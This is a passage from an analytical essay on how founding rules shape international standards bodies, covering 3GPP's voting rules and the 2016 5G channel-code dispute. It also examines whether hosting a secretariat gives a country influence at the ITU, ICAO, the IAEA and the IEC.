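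A month after the Copenhagen agreement, ARIB, TTC and TTA joined another American body, TIA, in a rival project called 3GPP2. According to Devopedia, an online reference site for software developers, the project was meant to develop cdmaOne into a 3G system, cdma2000, with a core network based on an American standard. The agreement let its signatories join other projects, and the Japanese and Korean standards bodies joined both because their countries' operators were divided between the two systems.

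### Companies, consensus and 71 percent

Companies do the technical work in 3GPP, and states have no seats. Under 3GPP's first working procedures (3GPP 1998), a company joins one of the partners, registers as an "individual member" of 3GPP and sends engineers to the technical groups. A Project Co-ordination Group, in which each partner has one vote, oversees the work.

The groups try to decide by consensus, which 3GPP (2025) defines as the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of those concerned. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast, a threshold that has not changed since 1998.

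When members have to choose between two options, the chair puts each to a separate yes-or-no vote. If 60 companies prefer option A and 40 prefer option B, neither reaches the required 71 percent and the group has no decision. A minority of 30 percent can therefore block a choice, so the group usually compromises by giving both sides something. Since 2009 a chair has also been able to declare a "working agreement" when only a small minority objects. Work continues on that basis, but anyone can challenge the agreement, which then needs 71 percent of the vote to stand.

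A company gains its vote in a 3GPP group at the second meeting it attends in person and loses it after missing three in a row. This favours companies that can afford to send engineers around the world several times a year.

Under 3GPP's patent rules, members should declare early any patents they think the standard will need, and the partners should encourage them to license those patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. 3GPP does not set a price or check whether a declared patent is needed, so negotiators and courts decide what "fair" means. A standards body that wants to become a partner must have a patent policy compatible with those of the existing partners, who admit newcomers by consensus.

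### How the American line ended

Qualcomm was in a strong position whichever project won, because W-CDMA also depended on its patents. It threatened to withhold licences unless the two 3G systems moved closer together, and it settled its patent dispute with Ericsson in March 1999. Operators from both camps then agreed to align some technical details, but the two systems remained separate and the ITU accepted both as 3G.

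For the fourth generation, 3GPP developed LTE, while Qualcomm promoted Ultra Mobile Broadband in 3GPP2. In November 2007 Verizon Wireless, the largest American operator of cdma2000, chose LTE. Vodafone, which owned 45 percent of Verizon Wireless, used 3GPP's system elsewhere, and the two companies wanted to use the same equipment. Qualcomm stopped developing Ultra Mobile Broadband a year later. 3GPP2's technical groups became inactive in the early 2010s, and Verizon switched off its cdma2000 network at the end of 2022.

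Arthur's model explains part of this. GSM had several times as many subscribers as cdmaOne in 1998, and each new one made equipment cheaper and roaming easier for the rest. But users in Arthur's model choose only once, whereas Verizon later switched to LTE. It could do so at unusually low cost because a new generation required new radio equipment anyway. Qualcomm had little reason to resist, since it could sell chips and licences for LTE too.

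The founders' choice of GSM thus became the world's choice, though this took about ten years and depended on Verizon, which had started with the rival cdma2000 standard. When Verizon moved to LTE, its customers began using SIM cards, which GSM phones had always carried and most American cdma2000 phones had lacked.

### China's own 3G standard

China was not among the signatories in Copenhagen. Its standards group, CWTS, joined in 1999. ETSI's *About 3GPP*, an early description of the project, lists CWTS among six partners. CCSA later replaced CWTS.

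The group brought a 3G design, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned China Academy of Telecommunications Technology (CATT) had developed with Siemens. Like the founders' TD-CDMA, it let the two directions of traffic take turns in one band. 3GPP's members added it to their specifications in 2001 as an option beside TD-CDMA. This layering was easy to agree on because nobody had to give anything up.

The Chinese government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the strongest of the three operators, W-CDMA to China Unicom, and cdma2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile signed up more than 200 million TD-SCDMA customers, but hardly any operator abroad used the system.

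TD-SCDMA had more influence on later generations. In 2007 3GPP's members agreed on a single time-sharing mode for LTE that could run alongside TD-SCDMA, and operators in many countries adopted it. Most 5G networks now also use bands in which uploads and downloads take turns. The founders' own TD-CDMA was barely used. China joined only months after the founders and had more success with its design than they had with TD-CDMA, largely because its government could guarantee a huge home market.

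### Three ways to repair a message

The best-known contest over 5G was about error-correcting codes. Radio signals fade and pick up noise, so some bits arrive wrong. The sender adds extra bits, computed from the message, so the receiver can find and fix the errors. The simplest method is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority, but this triples the amount of data sent.

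A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code checks groups of bits instead. Suppose the message is 101. The sender adds three check bits, which record whether the first and second bits differ (1 for yes), whether the second and third differ (1) and whether the first and third differ (0). The sender then transmits 101110. If the second bit arrives wrong, the receiver has 111110, so the first two checks fail and the third holds. If only one bit went wrong, it must be the second. The sender used six bits instead of nine.

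Real LDPC codes cover thousands of bits, but each check involves only a few of them, which is why the codes are called "low-density". A chip can run many checks at once, which suits fast connections. Robert Gallager invented these codes in his doctoral work at MIT around 1960, long before chips made them practical.

Turbo codes, which French researchers published in 1993, protected data from transmission errors in 3G and 4G. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in a shuffled order. The receiver's two decoders exchange estimates until they settle on an answer. Each decoder works through the message more or less in order, which makes very high speeds difficult to reach.

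Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer at Bilkent University, introduced polar codes in 2009. Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes* that, for an important class of channels, they allow data to be sent at the highest possible rate with an error rate as small as one likes. Suppose a channel loses half of all bits. To send two bits, the sender transmits one signal that records whether they differ and another that is the second bit. The receiver can work out the first bit only if both signals arrive, so it fails 75 percent of the time. Once it has the first bit, it can work out the second from either signal, so it then fails only 25 percent of the time.

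One of the two equally poor positions is now worse and the other is better. Repeating the step with four bits gives failure rates of about 94, 56, 44 and 6 percent. After many repetitions, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the others with zeros that the receiver expects. But the basic decoder recovers the bits one at a time, which takes too long for large blocks of data.

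Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, took an early interest. Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, said in a speech honouring Arıkan that Huawei first saw Arıkan's paper on 24 July 2008, when only a preliminary version existed (Xu 2018, *Huawei's Eric Xu*). The company spent the following years turning the theory into practical designs and patents.

### Gothenburg, Lisbon and Reno

3GPP's working group for the radio signal met in Gothenburg in August 2016 to compare codes for 5G mobile broadband. Companies backed three written proposals.

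| Proposal for data | Some of its supporters in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| LDPC | Qualcomm, Nokia, Samsung, Intel, MediaTek, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Verizon, Reliance Jio |
| Turbo, with LDPC for the highest speeds | Ericsson, LG, NEC, Orange, CATT |
| Polar | Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia, Vodafone |

The companies did not split along national lines. Four of China's main phone and equipment makers wanted LDPC, CATT supported turbo codes, and three European operators sided with Huawei. Some commercial interests are easier to see. Orange, the former France Télécom, had owned the original turbo patents. The basic LDPC patents had expired, but polar patents were still in force, and Huawei held the most. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes*, based on a simple search of Google Patents, found LDPC patents spread across many suppliers.

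*Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), by the British decoder company AccelerComm and its allies, quotes the chairman's plan after the Gothenburg meeting. The group would choose the data code at its next meeting, in Lisbon in October, and companies should supply any missing details, "especially focusing on LDPC". That wording suggests LDPC was already ahead.

In Lisbon, supporters of turbo codes argued that polar codes were risky. AccelerComm and others' *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), whose backers included Ericsson, LG and Sony, pointed out that nobody had yet sold a product that used them. The companies' calculations were more favorable to polar codes. A Chinese engineer's blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容* ("The polar code proposal that Huawei promoted"), reproduces figures from their papers. Huawei, which was promoting polar codes, calculated that a polar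 decoder could finish a block of any length in 16 microseconds. Qualcomm, which was promoting LDPC, calculated the same for LDPC. Turbo codes met that limit only for small blocks.

The group chose LDPC for large blocks of data. TechNode (2018), a news site that covers Chinese technology, reports that by then only Huawei voted for polar codes alone, while most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of LDPC and polar codes. The group postponed until its next meeting the choice for short blocks and for control signals, which tell a phone when and how to send and receive.

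That meeting was in a casino hotel in Reno, Nevada, from 14 to 18 November. Polar codes were better suited to short messages, because their slow decoder matters less when there are few bits to recover. Huawei had also gained allies. The blog post lists ZTE, Oppo and Xiaomi, which had wanted LDPC for data in August, among the supporters of Huawei's proposal. A reader who had attended the meeting wrote on 3G4G Blog's *5G New Radio NR architecture options* (2016) that three companies had presented polar decoders, two with results from chips. This answered some of the doubts raised in Lisbon.

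According to WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020), the companies at the Reno talks agreed to use LDPC for user data and polar codes for the control channel. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), a summary by analysts who were there, called this "an agreement of sorts". The agreement covered only mobile broadband and left the codes for other uses of 5G undecided.

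The outcome resembles ETSI's compromise of January 1998, and the 71 percent rule helps to explain both. In the two-bloc game described earlier, the blocs can only pick one standard or fail to agree, but the companies in Reno divided the standard into parts and gave each side one. The drawback is that every 5G phone and base station needs decoders for both codes. Huawei's share was smaller, since LDPC protects nearly all the traffic, but no phone can connect to a 5G network without the control channel.

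3GPP's specifications had included CATT's TD-SCDMA for fifteen years when an observer quoted by WIRED said that a Chinese company was entering such an agreement for the first time, "winning the right to be heard". But Huawei had won a place in the version of the standard that every country would use, which CATT had never managed.

### Lenovo's votes

Few people outside the industry noticed the contest until May 2018, a few weeks after the United States had barred American companies from supplying ZTE. TechNode reports that records of the coding votes, apparently public since 2016, began to spread on the Chinese internet on 9 May. They showed that Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, had voted for LDPC in Lisbon. Critics accused it of siding with Qualcomm against Huawei.

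Lenovo's retired founder, Liu Chuanzhi, answered on 16 May in a letter signed with two other executives. Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that he called for unity against a "war" on the company's honour. He explained that Lenovo had supported Qualcomm's proposal in the first round and Huawei's in the second, and wrote that Chinese companies should not be "torn apart by outsiders".

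Lenovo's vote could not have changed the result in Lisbon. If Huawei was the only company that voted to use polar codes alone, one more vote would still have left the proposal far short of 71 percent. China Policy's *global 5G standards* quotes Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, who argued that the debates were mainly technical and about companies' interests, not nations'. The Gothenburg list of supporters is consistent with her view.

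The episode may still have changed how Chinese companies vote. Under 3GPP's rules, members act in their own right, and in 2016 ZTE and Xiaomi could prefer LDPC without public criticism. After 2018 every Chinese company knew that voting against Huawei for commercial reasons might provoke a boycott. China Policy, a research firm in Beijing, concluded that firms had less room to follow their commercial interests. The founding rule that companies are the members has not changed, but it now protects them less from national politics than it did in 2016.

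### Counting patents, papers and chairs

One of the three ways researchers have tried to measure influence in 3GPP is by counting patents. The patent-data company IPlytics and the Technical University of Berlin counted the patent families (all the patents on one invention in different countries) that companies had declared for 5G by January 2020. Huawei led with 3,147, ahead of Samsung with 2,795, ZTE with 2,561, LG with 2,300, Nokia with 2,149 and Ericsson with 1,494. Two of the top three, Huawei and ZTE, were Chinese, although no Chinese body had signed 3GPP's founding agreement.

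These figures overstate what each company contributed, because companies declare their own patents and checks on earlier standards found that most declared patents were not essential. Counts of technical papers also put Huawei first, followed by Ericsson and Nokia, but a company can split one idea into several papers. Counts of chairs are harder to inflate. Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia Whitaker documented in 2021 how Chinese companies had gained leadership posts in standards bodies, including 3GPP. A chair must be impartial but decides when consensus exists, whether to call a vote and which option members vote on first.

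The founders anticipated some of this. The 1998 procedures let the Project Co-ordination Group refuse to appoint an elected chair if the result would be a "severe company or geographical imbalance". Members have since added stricter rules. Large companies often register several subsidiaries through different partners, and each subsidiary has a vote. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, the voting software has since February 2024 limited a corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one partner. For instance, a group with 12 subsidiaries in ETSI and three in CCSA now has 11 votes instead of 15.

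In February 2025 the Project Co-ordination Group added rules on who may lead. Candidates now count towards the region of their company's headquarters, so a Chinese or American company cannot put forward a candidate as European through its ETSI membership. A working group has a chair and two vice chairs, and companies from one partner may not hold all three posts, or two of them for more than four years in a row. Both limits do not apply if nobody else stands. Term limits have the same exception, and a November 2025 3GPP newsletter reports that the chair of one radio group had just begun a sixth two-year term.

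The rules restrict whichever region has gained the most posts, without naming any country. The group responsible for the overall system looked balanced in June 2026. WhatTheSpec's *Cheat sheet*, quoting the record of the group's meeting, lists a chair from Intel and vice chairs from China Mobile, LG Electronics and Deutsche Telekom.

### Huawei and the American restrictions

In March 2019 members elected Georg Mayer, a Huawei engineer, to chair that group. Two months later the American government put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American technology. Engineers exchange technical information at standards meetings, so lawyers at some American companies advised staff to say little while Huawei's delegates were in the room.

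The US government first allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards under a temporary licence, but ended this in August 2019. In April 2020 a group of senators warned that the uncertainty was reducing American companies' influence. That June the Commerce Department changed its rules so that companies could share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a licence.

Huawei's membership was never in much danger. Under 3GPP's procedures, a company loses its membership only if it stops belonging to a partner organization, for example by resigning or being expelled, and Huawei belonged to partners outside the United States. Members re-elected Mayer in 2021, and he served until 2023. The restrictions did far more damage outside 3GPP, as American rules cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020 and several governments kept its equipment out of their 5G networks.

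The United States won the dispute over telephone settlement rates by limiting what its own companies could do, which worked because foreign operators needed those companies' payments. The same method failed in 3GPP. When American engineers fell silent, the work continued without them, and the US government had to change its rules.

### India's version of 5G

3GPP added India's standards body, TSDSI, at the end of 2014, according to the change history of its procedures. Indian engineers wanted each 5G mast to cover more of the countryside, where villages are spread out. They modified 3GPP's specifications so that phones could send a stronger signal back to distant masts, and called the result 5Gi. The ITU accepted it as a separate 5G standard, and TSDSI published it as India's own.

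Indian operators and equipment makers objected to 5Gi. A separate variant would have needed its own chips and phones in a market that depends on cheap, mass-produced devices. In December 2021, TSDSI and the other 3GPP partners agreed to merge 5Gi into 3GPP's next release, and TSDSI stopped developing it separately. When commercial 5G began in India in October 2022, operators used 3GPP's system.

India had the same aim as China had with TD-SCDMA, but it had less power over its operators. The Chinese government owned China Mobile and could tell it what to build, while India's largest operators are private companies that were free to refuse. In the two-bloc game, India would have been alone in choosing its favourite standard. It did get a useful feature into the common standard without having been a founder. 3GPP has also had a rule for such cases since 2006. Any option required by a country's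 regulators must go into the specifications, and technical groups should not debate whether to include it.

### 6G in 2026

3GPP's members are now writing Release 21, the first specifications for 6G. They set the timetable at a June 2026 meeting in Singapore (Chen 2026, *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline*). They are due to fix the release's functions in December 2028 and the detailed interfaces in March 2029 (Mercer 2026, *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*). Commercial services should follow around 2030.

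The 2016 compromise is the starting point for 6G. 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), a working draft from an August 2025 meeting in Bengaluru, takes LDPC and polar codes as the baseline and 5G's waveforms as the benchmark for other proposals. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025), which moderators from ZTE and Apple drafted two months later, repeats the baseline and calls for extensions that meet 6G's needs. Juan Montojo, a vice president at Qualcomm, writes in *Building the 6G standard* (2026) that 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio signal.

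The two codes chosen in Reno have persisted, but the evidence for lock-in is weak. Alternatives exist, but no influential member appears to be pushing to remove either code. 5G and 6G will also have to share frequencies for years, which gives everyone a reason to keep the two generations similar. An installed base does not always protect a code. Turbo codes were in every 3G and 4G phone and had Ericsson's backing, but they lost in 2016 because they could not keep up with 5G's speeds. The Reno codes face no comparable problem so far.

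Members have yet to settle how 6G's core network will use artificial intelligence. *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) lists three possibilities: building AI into existing network functions, giving it a separate domain, or designing the network around software agents. 3GPP's 1998 founding agreement dealt with patents and copyright in specifications but did not mention data. According to the meeting record that WhatTheSpec quotes, the system group's chair was asked to consult the Project Co-ordination Group about legal requirements for data to train an AI model for 3GPP's work.

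### What the founders fixed

3GPP's 1998 procedures are still recognizable. Companies are still the members, decisions need consensus or a 71 percent vote, and the patent terms are almost word for word the same. All five founding bodies are still partners, though T1 is now called ATIS. In *Procedures for the New Age* (Hayes), an article about how members revised the procedures, the head of the group that maintains them calls them 3GPP's "key foundational" document.

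Influence in 3GPP, by contrast, has shifted a great deal since 1998. Several companies that mattered then no longer make mobile networks. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Nokia took over the network businesses of Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel-Lucent. Huawei had little influence when 3GPP began but later led the counts of both patents and papers. It rose under rules written before it arrived, so Krasner's claim that rules shift when power shifts does not fit 3GPP's procedures well. The claim fits the technical choices better, since Huawei's growing strength earned polar codes a place in 5G.

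The newcomers have had little reason to challenge the founding rules. The patent terms once favoured Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia, which held the patents that others needed. Huawei now holds such patents too, and in 2021 it announced it would charge up to $2.50 for each 5G phone. The 71 percent rule also helped Huawei, because a simple majority might have chosen LDPC for all of 5G. On the second of the three questions, the rules persist because the members who could challenge them also benefit from them.

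Some of the founding text is out of date. In the 2025 procedures, the article stating 3GPP's purpose still describes a 3G system based on the GSM core, with later additions for LTE, and does not mention 5G. 3GPP's members have meanwhile designed a new core for 5G, although many operators still run their 5G radio networks on the 4G core. As with the ITU's accounting-rate clauses, readers can learn little from the wording about what members do.

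Two Japanese standards bodies took part in the founding in Copenhagen, so Japan has two votes in the Project Co-ordination Group, while the whole of Europe has one. When there were five partners, and later six, the two Japanese bodies could together block a proposal that all the others supported, because even four votes out of six are only 67 percent. Since India joined as the seventh partner, the other five can pass a proposal with 71.4 percent of the votes, which is just enough. The 2025 leadership rules treat the two Japanese bodies as one, but each keeps its own vote.

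## Does it matter where the secretariat sits?

Most founders choose a city for the secretariat, and members rarely reopen the choice. The ITU's secretariat has moved once since 1869, while ICAO and the IAEA are still in the cities where they began work. 3GPP's founders, however, gave it no headquarters of its own, and ETSI's staff in the south of France have supported it from the start. A seat might give the host country influence over standards even if that country had little part in the founding. Austria, for instance, was not among the twelve states that drafted the IAEA's Statute, but it has hosted the Agency since 1957.

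### What a host could do

In 1945 Wilfred Jenks, an official of the International Labour Organization and later its director-general, published advice on where governments should put the new international bodies they were planning. He preferred established democracies and warned against places dominated by a great power. He also advised against national capitals, even in small states, because a government can most easily interfere with an organization nearby. By these criteria, New York was a doubtful choice for the UN, and Shanghai is a doubtful choice for the new AI organization based there.

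A host could gain influence in several ways. Organizations hire local people for clerical work, and residents may also find it easier to apply for professional posts. Delegates need visas, which the host can refuse. In 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. If the host's language is also the working language, its officials can read drafts more easily than others. They can also visit the staff at any time, which a poor country without a local delegation can't do. The staff keep the registers and master texts, so a government with influence over the staff might affect which entries count or how a summary describes a disagreement.

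Governments limit these advantages through headquarters agreements, which typically protect an organization's premises and staff from local courts and taxes. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2004), which audits UN bodies, noted that organizations make these agreements when they first open premises in a country, and that most UN organizations did so decades ago. The host's obligations, too, are therefore often set when an organization is founded.

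If hosts influence standards, then standards should change when a secretariat moves, or favour the host more than its industry and market explain. Moves are hard to interpret because members often relocate a secretariat at the same conference where they rewrite its rules.

### From Bern to Geneva

The telegraph union had no permanent staff until its bureau opened in Bern in 1869. According to ITU, the bureau collected information from members and shared it among them. The Swiss government supervised the bureau and appointed its directors, all of them Swiss. None of the other hosts considered here has had that much control over staff.

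Switzerland gained little from hosting the bureau. Conferences of all the members set transit fees, and Switzerland had one vote like everyone else. The bureau published the list of radio call signs, but Switzerland has only those beginning with HB and HE, while the United States has all those beginning with K, N or W. The bureau worked in French, the language of the 1865 convention and of European diplomacy, although most people in Bern speak German.

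In 1947 a conference in Atlantic City ended Swiss supervision of the ITU, tied it to the UN and chose Geneva, where the UN had its European office, as the secretariat's new seat. The secretariat moved there from Bern the next year. Operators still split accounting rates in half, countries kept their call signs, and the frequency register still gave priority by date. The ITU gained new working languages and a board to examine frequency claims, but its members had decided on both in Atlantic City and could have introduced them in Bern.

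The IEC, the standards body for electrical equipment, moved from London to Geneva in the same year. Its British general secretary, Charles Le Maistre, ran it until 1952 and had also headed the ISA, a sister body for other industries. *The International Electrotechnical Commission* (2023) compares how the two fared in the Second World War. The ISA's statutes tied its officers' terms to a general meeting at least every three years. It last met in 1939, so nobody could claim to act for it after 1942. The IEC survived because its simpler rules let Le Maistre stay in office until members could meet again. Its later move to Geneva did not interrupt its work.

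### Montreal, and the offer from Doha

Many aviation rules changed soon after the secretariat moved from Paris to Montreal, which looks more like a host effect, but the membership had changed too. The United States had stayed out of the Paris commission and then called the Chicago conference, and American equipment would probably have done as well if the staff had remained in Paris.

Canada, the new host, had no visible advantage. It spoke against the American distance-measuring equipment in 1960, but the ICAO Council, which meets in Montreal, approved it anyway. In 1976 Canadian pilots went on strike over plans to let controllers in Quebec speak French to pilots. ICAO already allowed controllers to use the local language, and the dispute did not change its rules.

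Since 1958 the Convention has let the Assembly move ICAO's seat if three-fifths of all members agree. In April 2013 Qatar offered to take the organization to Doha, with a new building and money for the move. It complained about Montreal's winters, the city's distance from much of the world and visa delays. Qatar needed the votes of 115 of the 191 members. Canada lobbied hard, Qatar withdrew the offer in May before any vote, and ICAO agreed to stay in Montreal until 2036. Qatar did not propose any change to technical rules, and the Council would still have needed a two-thirds majority to adopt such rules in Doha.

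Offering more money doesn't always win the right to host a secretariat. In its 2012 bid to host a new scientific panel on biodiversity, South Korea offered to pay more than half the panel's yearly operating budget. It led Germany in every round of voting except the last, and the secretariat went to Bonn.

### Vienna and Sophia Antipolis

Austria became neutral in 1955, which made Vienna acceptable to both superpowers as the seat of the IAEA. The strongest sign of host influence on safeguards is that Kurt Waldheim, an Austrian diplomat, chaired the committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 in 1970–71. But the dispute over its terms was between West Germany and Japan on one side and the superpowers and Canada on the other. Waldheim was probably a convenient chair because Austria was neutral and had no nuclear power station to protect.

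Austria's later history is better evidence. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up their only nuclear power station, and their governments have opposed nuclear power for decades. Yet the IAEA, which is based in Vienna, still has a statutory duty to promote it.

ETSI's support team for 3GPP works in Sophia Antipolis, a science park near Nice. It maintains the specifications, enters approved changes and writes meeting reports, while engineers from member companies make the decisions at meetings in places like Lisbon and Reno. France has no obvious advantage in 3GPP, which in 2016 chose other codes for 5G over turbo codes, a French invention.

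ETSI influenced 3GPP more than France did. The 71 percent threshold was ETSI's rule before 3GPP adopted it. Many 3GPP documents also have numbers based on GSM document numbers. For example, the GSM document on signalling between phone and network, 04.08, became 3GPP's 24.008. But ETSI was a founding partner and brought the GSM specifications with it, so it would probably have had this influence from any city.

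### Who gets the jobs

Location affects who works for an international organization. A country's share of UN Secretariat staff depends mainly on where the headquarters are, the country's political representation and its diplomacy. In the UN's first years, Americans held over 30 percent of the roughly 80 most senior posts, partly because it was hard to recruit people to New York from outside North America.

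The UN stayed in New York, but the American share of its senior posts declined until around 1980 and then recovered only slightly, according to the nationalities of officials listed in its yearbooks from 1947 to 2007. Few of the posts that Americans lost went to rising powers. Between 1965 and 2005, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18 to 13 percent of the world's population, but their share of senior posts rose from 41 to 45 percent. China held about 1 percent of senior posts on average, while Sweden, with 0.1 percent of the world's population, held 4.3 percent. West Germany and Japan had no senior posts for the first twenty years, but since the 1970s each country's share of the posts has been more than double its share of the world's population.

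Diplomatic effort predicts these posts better than anything else. When a country's share of the world's embassies rises by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rises by 0.6 to 0.7 points, after allowing for population, wealth, education and UN dues. Embassies may not be the cause, since a government that wants influence may pursue both. But the distribution of posts favours the 1945 allies as a group, and they are spread across three continents, so the headquarters' location in New York cannot explain it.

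More recent evidence shows some change. *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (2021) followed countries' staff numbers in 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015. It found that staff had become more representative of the world's population, that mainly powerful states had lost share, and that the shift was strongest in large, prominent organizations. Parizek and Stephen, in *The long march through the institutions*, looked at Brazil, Russia, India and China over two decades and found only minor gains. The four countries' representation grew at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the WTO but fell in the UN system. Both findings can be true because many smaller and poorer countries also gained staff. Parizek and Stephen conclude that staffing is only loosely related to economic size, partly because of path dependence.

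A country also gains professional staff when one of its citizens is head or deputy head of an organization. Across 25 UN bodies between 1996 and 2022, including the ITU, ICAO and the IAEA, such countries gained about 4 percent more professional staff each year than they otherwise would have. At that rate, a country with 100 professionals would have about 120 after five years. The estimate compares each country with itself over time in the same organization, so it excludes any permanent advantage from being a founder or host. Part of the gain came with higher voluntary funding from governments whose citizens led the organization. There was no such effect for clerical and support staff, whom organizations mostly hire locally.

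Staff numbers are only indirect evidence about standards. The board of UN agency heads publishes yearly tables of staff by duty station, grade and nationality (CEB, 2025). A researcher could use them to estimate how many extra jobs a host gets, but not to find out whether those employees changed a rule.

### Posts that belong to a country

Kleine (2013) explains in *Trading Control* why a government might care more about one division than about the whole organization. Suppose state A wants an organization to go easy on state-owned companies, while state B wants generous consumer protection. They could agree to support each other, but B might take A's help and then break its promise after a change of government. If A's people run the division for state-owned companies and B's people run the one for consumer protection, neither state can easily undo the bargain. Kleine calls these divisions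 "national chiefdoms" and predicts that the states with the strongest interest in a subject will hold them.

Most of Kleine's evidence comes from the European Commission, whose members promise to take no instructions from governments. Commissioners' private offices grew from an average of four people in the late 1960s to fourteen by the mid-1970s, and most of the staff came from the commissioner's own country and passed on objections from home. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU budget than they received, dominated the budget department. Kleine cites an analysis of 70 proposals from 1996 to 2000, which found that the Commission's position was closer to that of the responsible commissioner's home country. She says governments mostly chose politicians from the governing party over specialists, which is her answer to the possible objection that they simply send experts in the subjects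 they know best.

The UN has similar arrangements. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* notes that the General Assembly has declared that a senior official's successor should generally not come from the same country. But The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes peacekeeping as a French monopoly, political affairs as American, counter-terrorism as Russian and humanitarian affairs as British. All four departments have their headquarters in New York. The four countries all have permanent seats on the Security Council, and Kleine traces the practice to an informal agreement among the permanent members during the Cold War.

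Under the best-known bargain of this kind, a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank, although both institutions are in Washington. The table counts permanent heads up to late 2026.

| Body | Seat | Heads | Heads from the host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, since 1948 | Geneva | 12 | 1 |
| ICAO | Montreal | 13 | 1 |
| IAEA | Vienna | 6 | 0 |
| IMF | Washington | 12 | 0 |
| World Bank | Washington | 14 | 14 |

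The ITU's only Swiss head was its last director in Bern, who stayed on after the move to Geneva. ICAO is based in Montreal, but only one of its secretaries-general has been Canadian, while three have been French.

Kleine's theory may fit technical bodies less well. She expects fewer of these bargains in organizations that cover a narrow range of subjects, because members have less to trade. The WTO, for example, has a tacit rule that nobody chairs a committee on a subject in which their own country has strong interests, so an Australian would not chair the one on agriculture. The ITU and ICAO are probably closer to the WTO than to the Commission.

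A body can make its secretariat more independent without moving it. At the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, the secretariat's independence has been in dispute without any argument about location. *Back to Basics*, by Daugirdas and Linos, describes how the G7 countries set up the task force in 1989 as a temporary project. It now has a permanent secretariat of 65 people at the OECD in Paris. In 2017 and 2018 key European members wanted to make it a full international organization, but American negotiators held back, perhaps because the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty. When its executive secretary, David Lewis, resigned in 2021, he argued that a "strong, independent, impartial secretariat" was the best protection against domination by individual states.

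### Committee secretariats at ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC both have central offices in Geneva, but national member bodies run the secretariats of their technical committees from their own countries. A committee's secretariat manages the drafting. It arranges meetings, circulates drafts, collects comments and nominates the chair. At the IEC, a management board appoints the secretariat and the chair. The secretary can also propose a new standard, which goes ahead if a simple majority of the committee's participating members approve it and at least four of them, or five in larger committees, promise to work on it. A well-connected secretariat can therefore start a project even if many members are indifferent.

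At the end of 2021 the IEC had 212 committees and subcommittees, and rich industrial countries ran most of the secretariats. Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands were the three small countries that regularly held more than one during the Cold War. Only Switzerland hosted the IEC's office, so its electrical industry is a likelier explanation for its secretariats than the office in Geneva. Taking part was also expensive, because participants have always paid their own costs.

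China has gained the most since then, going from five secretariats in 2000 to twelve at the start of 2022. Over the same period Russia lost its only one and South Africa went from two to one. China has also had a guaranteed seat on the management board since 2011, and in 2019 members elected Shu Yinbiao, the chairman of a Chinese state-owned power company, as the IEC's president. According to *The International Electrotechnical Commission*, a former IEC chief executive confirmed that this was a deliberate response to China's rise. The IEC wanted China to have a stake in the organization rather than build a rival. It accommodated China by giving it posts, as the UN did for West Germany and Japan, and did not have to move its headquarters.

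Poorer countries gained much less. Since 2001 the IEC has let developing countries take part to a limited extent without paying for membership. More than a hundred participants in this programme submitted only 59 comments on draft standards between 2004 and 2020, while the IEC wrote or revised thousands. Some told interviewers that they heard about the work too late to contribute. An office in Geneva didn't help them, because the committees had the information they lacked.

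Büthe and Mattli also stress timely information in *The New Global Rulers*. Running a committee's secretariat helps a country get that information, because the secretariat handles every draft. But it is hard to tell how much influence the secretariat adds, because the countries that volunteer to run committees tend to be those whose companies would be influential anyway. The same is true of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose secretariat the American national body runs from the United States.

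## Founding terms that were rewritten, and studies of many organizations

The ITU, ICAO, the IAEA and 3GPP are well known partly because they lasted, so they are a biased sample that leaves out bodies that collapsed, such as 3GPP's rival 3GPP2. This bias can understate or exaggerate the founders' influence. Suppose governments set up 100 bodies, of which 40 keep their founding terms and thrive, 30 rewrite them and survive, and 30 keep them and collapse. Then 57 percent of the survivors kept their founding terms, compared with 70 percent of all the bodies, so studying only the survivors would make founding terms look easier to change than they were. If most of the collapsed bodies had rewritten their terms, studying only the survivors would make founders look more powerful than they were.

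Members seldom leave international organizations. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, counts 488 exits from 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022, an average of less than one per organization. Data on withdrawals from 532 organizations suggest that an exit does not usually hasten an organization's end, but a founding member's exit can. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organization seems more likely to survive, often because the other members reform it or the state returns. Founders may therefore matter to an organization's survival for reasons other than their wealth.

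A better test of founders' influence needs bodies whose founding terms did change, and evidence from many organizations at once.

### Intelsat's two agreements

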